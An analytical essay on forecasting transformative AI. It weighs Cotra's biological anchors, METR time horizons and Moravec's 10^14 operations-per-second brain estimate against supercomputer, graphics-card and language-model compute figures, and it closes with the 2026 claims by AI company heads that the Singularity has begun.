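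In all of these post-mortems, the critics can only compare the forecast of 2050 with newer forecasts, which Alexander says mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, because nobody has yet built AI that everyone accepts as transformative. Researchers have measured the growth in computing and the improvement in algorithms, but the claim that 3 × 10^34 FLOP is the right target remains untested. A corrected model that gives 2030 may agree with current opinion only because people adjusted both to the same recent progress.

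*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, argues that correcting one input does not save the method. It accepts that multiplying several rough guesses can often produce a good estimate. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every guess is roughly right. If one guess is unrelated to the quantity being estimated, neither multiplying nor averaging will help. The reply treats the nematodes as a sign that the process had gone wrong, and compares defending the average to trusting an economist whose growth forecast balances the Second Coming against the arrival of aliens.

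The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new methods have arrived. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Alexander considers this a modest change to the trend. The reply argues that it is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it weakened the link between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. A commenter on the reply objected that the technique soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

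Cotra's method looks better as a guide to whether more computing would lead to more capable AI than as a way to predict a date. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a cause in an earlier review. Cotra allowed for uncertainty in the total computing needed for training, but used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved, which made her forecast look less sensitive to those rates than it was.

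### Measuring tasks instead of brains

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models to find each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. Cotra's similarly named horizon length was a guess about training, not a test result.

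Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how the new kind of forecast works. It uses the same formula as Moravec's forecast, with task length in place of computing power. It assumes that time horizons double every 170 days, and calculates that models would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, enough to go from about 25 minutes to a working month. AI research might then speed up substantially because AI would be doing much of it.

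The choice of a month is still a judgement. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that the threshold for AI to begin improving itself in earnest was between a few weeks and a few months. Raising the threshold from one month to four adds two doublings, or less than a year. A doubling time of 120 days instead of 170 cuts the four-year wait to under three years.

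Kokotajlo started from Cotra's model. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, his main change was to discard the biological anchors and use his own estimates of the computing that AGI would need. After replacing the values he disagreed with in her spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. A critic asked him what the model contributed if it could produce either 2030 or 2050, depending on whose intuitions went into it.

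Time horizons partly address that complaint, because a forecaster can no longer choose the starting point. The AI Futures team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Like Cotra's model, the team's model includes a required amount of effective compute. But the team sets that amount by estimating how much more computing it would take to reach a long enough time horizon, so the calculation no longer uses the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2026 the team also added measures of how much AI already speeds up the people who develop it and how much money it earns.

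Once Cotra and others had decided that automating AI research was the important milestone, they could use these measures to track progress toward it more directly, and had less need for biological comparisons. But METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and Alexander cautions that a horizon of several weeks on METR's graph may not mean that a model can do several weeks of a researcher's job.

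## What happened when hardware passed the threshold

In 2005, BlueGene/L, a supercomputer that IBM developed with the US government's nuclear security agency, became the first computer to pass Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) gives its speed as 1.37 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Engineers doubled its size over the next few months, raising its speed to 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* (2005) described it as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. eWeek did not explain the basis for this comparison, which implies a speed of about 10^14 operations per second for the brain.

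Human-level AI did not appear that year, and Moravec had not expected it to, since his forecast was for a computer costing $1,000.

### Supercomputers

TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, also known as double precision. On that test, supercomputers passed 10^14, 10^15 and 10^18 on these dates:

| Speed passed | First machine on the list | Date | Score at 64 bits, FLOP/s |
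|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L, Livermore | June 2005 | 1.37 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, Los Alamos | May 2008 | 1.03 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | Frontier, Oak Ridge | May 2022 | 1.10 × 10^18 |

BlueGene/L was the only machine above 10^14 operations per second in TOP500's *November 2005* list (2005). All ten of the fastest machines in the *June 2008* list (2008) had passed that figure. *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* reports that Roadrunner reached a petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second, at 3:30 a.m. on 26 May 2008.

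Frontier's place in the table is less certain. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) calls it the first true exascale machine, but insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China, by many accounts, already had two exascale machines and had not submitted either to the list.

From BlueGene/L to Frontier, the top speed on the TOP500 list doubled about every 16 months. In the four years since, it has doubled only once. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). To reach the 5 × 10^19 that Villarreal forecasts for 2031, the top speed would have to double four and a half times in five years. Dettmers's threshold of 10^21 is almost nine doublings away. The list may understate progress, though, because submission is voluntary and many of the data centres that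 AI companies use are not on it.

Supercomputers run faster with less precise arithmetic, and their ranking changes too. El Capitan does 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits and 1.67 × 10^19 on a test that allows a mix of precisions. That ninefold difference is as much as supercomputers used to gain in about four years. LineShine ranks first on the 64-bit test but fourth on the mixed one. AI programs usually work well with low precision, so the mixed test is the better guide to how fast these machines could run them.

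### A graphics card for about $1,000

In April 2004, Moravec predicted that his $1,000 computer would arrive in about 2030. The cheapest large machine he cited in *Robot Predictions Evolution* was a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes at Virginia Tech, which performed just over 10^13 operations per second and cost about $6 million. At that price, 10^14 operations per second would have cost up to $60 million.

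Graphics cards closed most of the gap. They contain thousands of small processors that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. The RTX 2080 Ti, which PCGamesN's *Nvidia Turing GPU* reports went on sale in September 2018, belonged to the first generation of NVIDIA's gaming cards with tensor cores, circuits built to multiply grids of numbers. Whether it reached 10^14 depends on the kind of arithmetic. The ratings that NVIDIA gives for its own version of the card come to:

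| Arithmetic | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 4-bit whole numbers, tensor cores | 4.6 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 32-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 64-bit | 4.4 × 10^11 |

The highest rating is about a thousand times the lowest. At 64 bits, the precision used in the Linpack test, BlueGene/L was still 300 times as fast as the card. At 16 bits, the card passed the threshold for $1,199, or about $775 in 1998 dollars based on US consumer prices.

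In January 2025 a gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, reached 10^14 operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, with a rating of 1.05 × 10^14. According to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, it launched at $1,999, or about $1,030 in 1998 dollars. Moravec's $1,000 was meant to buy a whole computer. The RTX 5080 launched at half the 5090's price, which leaves about $490 of the $1,000 for the other parts. It performs 2.3 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits but only 5.6 × 10^13 at 32 bits.

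Moravec's hardware forecast was very accurate. By the start of 2025, about five years before his date, a $1,000 computer had passed his threshold if 16-bit arithmetic counts, and had reached half of it if only 32-bit arithmetic counts. Kurzweil's price curve, which uses rented AI chips, gives a slightly earlier date.

Moravec derived 10^14 from programs that detect edges in pictures by repeating the same small calculation at a million points. Few jobs suit a graphics card better, because it reaches its top speed only on work that it can split into thousands of identical parts. This weakens the possible objection that the card is more specialized than the general-purpose computers Moravec rated. The RTX 5090 falls much further short on memory, with 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of what he expected.

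### What one copy of a language model uses

For each token that a language model reads or writes, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, which in a mixture-of-experts model is only some of them. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (October 2026) gives 49 billion active parameters for the French company's model of that name. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, running it takes:

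2 FLOP × 49 × 10^9 parameters × 100 tokens per second ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s

That is a tenth of Moravec's threshold, and the model writes far faster than anyone can talk. At five tokens per second, close to human reading speed, it needs only 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The formula omits the work of relating each token to the earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. It also omits the time spent fetching parameters from memory, which is often the main limit on speed.

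Developers can run a thousand copies of the model on the same problem and keep the best answer. Each copy uses a tenth of Moravec's figure, but together they use 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundred times his figure. This is one reason it would be wrong to conclude that the model does a person's thinking with a tenth of the brain's computing power.

A model may also write a very long chain of reasoning before it answers. This leaves the rate unchanged but increases the total number of operations, so the total is the better comparison for hard problems. By Moravec's figure, a person working on a problem for a 40-hour week uses 1.4 × 10^19 operations. The model could write about 150 million tokens with the same number of operations.

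A brain's 10^14 operations per second have to cover learning as well as acting, while the model's 10^13 cover only acting, because most of its learning happened before anyone used it. The brain's operations also have to cover seeing, keeping its balance and moving a body. The computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4 would be enough to run a model of Mistral's size at 100 tokens per second for 1.6 million years.

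The calculation also covers only one model. Developers often keep the sizes of their strongest models secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for those models. A model with a hundred times as many active parameters would need 10^15 FLOP/s to run at the same speed.

### What the software can do

Software has caught up with people fastest in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved.

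In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

People still do better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. This is the fairest figure for comparing models because every model uses the same harness. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's methods for managing which information stays available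 to the model.

The gap with people on this test may not last. The best score in March 2026 was about half a percent. The difference between the two harnesses also suggests that much of what Astra lacked was a good way to keep track of what it had found out. Better surrounding software could provide that without more operations per second.

Learning on the job is a harder problem. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out that a language model's parameters do not change while it runs. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Riemer and Peter write that the model was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from what it did. This is true of the parameters, but a model can save notes and read them later, and its developers can train the next version on records of its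 work. Neither is much like the way an employee gets steadily better at a job over a year.

Robots, the subject of Moravec's forecast, are further behind. Nobody has shown one that can do the range of physical work an ordinary adult can, though Moravec allowed an extra decade for this, until 2040. In 2004 he described vehicles that his company, Seegrid, was building to navigate by sight. They ran at about a billion operations per second, which on his scale matched the intelligence of a guppy.

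### Was the number right and the software late?

Anyone who still thinks 10^14 is about right can argue that the hardware came first and the programs followed. But a forecast that doesn't specify which machine counts can fit almost any history, because the length of the delay depends on the machine it is measured from. The delay is more than 20 years and still growing if measured from BlueGene/L, since software still cannot do everything people do, but only a few years if measured from the first $1,000 computers above the threshold.

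A better test is what the old machines could have done with today's software. At its June 2005 Linpack speed, and with enough memory, BlueGene/L could have run Mistral's model at about 1,400 tokens per second. So a computer fast enough to run a capable language model existed in 2005, before any such model did. But BlueGene/L was too slow to train the strongest of these models. Grok 4 would have taken about 116,000 years.

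In 1976 McCarthy proposed running the right program on a slow computer as a test. To run a language model, a PDP-10 would need more than a day for each token, even if it could hold the model. McCarthy was right that the hardware to run a program could be available while the program was still missing. But for language models, Moravec was also right that finding the program takes much more computing than McCarthy's view allowed.

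The closeness of 10^13 and 10^14 is weak support for Moravec's estimate, because the lower figure depends at least as much on the price of chips as on how much computation thinking requires. Developers choose how many active parameters a model has partly by what they can afford to run for millions of users. If chips were ten times cheaper, they would probably build bigger models, and each copy would perform more operations per second.

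### Was it too high?

K. Eric Drexler argued that the brain might need less computing than Moravec thought. In Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he maintained that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s already exceeds the brain's functional capacity. His method resembles Moravec's, but it uses trained neural networks in place of hand-written vision programs:

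1. Find an AI system that does some narrow task about as well as people. One of Drexler's examples was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, which needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to run.
2. Estimate how much of the brain does the same task. For speech recognition, he used about a thousandth.
3. Scale up. If a thousandth of the brain is worth 10^9 FLOP/s, the whole brain is worth 10^12, and a machine doing 10^15 has a thousand times its capacity.

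Drexler judged that plausible values across his examples gave the machine about ten or more times the brain's computing power. A factor of ten would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as Moravec's figure, so his argument supports 10^14 as an upper limit and allows for a much lower one. He recognised that learning could take more computing, but pointed out that developers need to train a system only once and can then spread the computing this takes over any number of copies. He concluded that by the time anyone writes software with broad abilities, the hardware available to run it will be well beyond human capacity.

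The second step is the weak one, because turning speech into text is only part of what a listener's brain does with speech. The listener also recognises the speaker, notices the tone and understands the meaning. Nobody can identify the brain tissue that does exactly what Deep Speech 2 does, but if transcription alone occupies a hundred-thousandth of the brain, the same calculation gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

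Estimates based on other tasks are higher. Computers in self-driving cars can use 300 to 400 trillion low-precision operations per second to recognise objects through a few cameras, and they still make mistakes that a person would not. If that job takes a tenth of the brain, the whole brain would be equivalent to more than 3 × 10^15 operations per second. This estimate could also be far too high, because engineers have little reason to save operations on a chip that is already in the car.

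Even so, Drexler's prediction about capacity has held up well for language. Existing hardware can run many copies of a capable model. At 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, LineShine would have enough arithmetic capacity for more than 200,000 copies of Mistral's model. For reading and writing text, 10^14 operations per second per worker now looks too high as a minimum, though we can conclude little about robots from the same evidence.

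### Or did it measure the wrong thing?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how AI might be modeled on the brain, argues that the hardware for human-level AI already exists and that only the algorithms are missing. If he is right, passing 10^14 operations per second was a real milestone, but trends in chip prices can't predict when human-level AI will arrive, because that depends on when someone discovers the right algorithms.

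*We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, an essay by another author, reaches the similar conclusion that AI is held back by a missing theoretical insight. It gets there by ruling out data, hardware, and the difficulty of writing the software. The essay argues that data is not the problem because the internet holds more than a person's genes and life experience combined. It also argues that more hardware would not bring existing algorithms to human level, and that the software is not too hard to write because the brain's core learning algorithm would probably fit in a handful of scientific papers.

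The claim about hardware has held up worst. Developers used far more hardware for neural networks, and the resulting models now solve research-level mathematics problems. Developers also changed their training methods, so the results do not prove that hardware alone was enough. Byrnes's position is harder to dismiss, because the models still lack people's ability to keep learning throughout their lives from much less data. If that ability requires a different algorithm, more chips may not provide it.

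Moravec's objection to McCarthy, that slow computers also keep people from finding the right program, applies to Byrnes too. A graphics card might be fast enough to run a human-level AI but far too slow to discover one. Somebody who thinks the details of synapses matter could add that a card's memory cannot hold those details for 100 trillion synapses. One working program on an ordinary computer would confirm Byrnes's claim, but failing to find that program for another decade would not refute it.

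Of these explanations, missing algorithms fit the timing best. Computers that could run a good language model existed long before anyone could make one. Training methods, data and training compute changed in between, and Moravec's threshold does not account for any of them. The threshold does seem to have been useful as a rough guide to the size of computer a capable program might run on, which is closer to what he derived it for.

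### The Singularity claims of 2026

Several heads of AI companies now say the Singularity has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and reports that Elon Musk has said the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed the world in its "foothills".

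The claims that Axios reports are based mainly on AI having started to do AI research, and none relies on a figure for the brain's computing power. Axios uses "singularity" for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, and reports Anthropic's view that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an independent check would be useful.

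Axios also reports that no company has achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still choose the research goals, check the results and manage the data centres. The companies have money at stake, since investors are putting hundreds of millions of dollars into firms that promise self-improving AI.

Riemer and Peter reject the claims outright. They use the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to keep improving themselves. They argue that today's models fail the second condition because every improvement still depends on training or engineering that people start. This is a fair description of who is in charge, but progress could still become very fast if AI did nearly all the work in a process that people had started.

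The University of Sydney researchers' objection to the first condition also applies to the parity threshold. They deny that people and machines are moving up a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Giving the brain's power as a single number encourages people to imagine such a scale, with humans at 10^14 operations per second. Kurzweil's Singularity, the merging of human and machine intelligence, is a different event from the one Altman and Musk describe.
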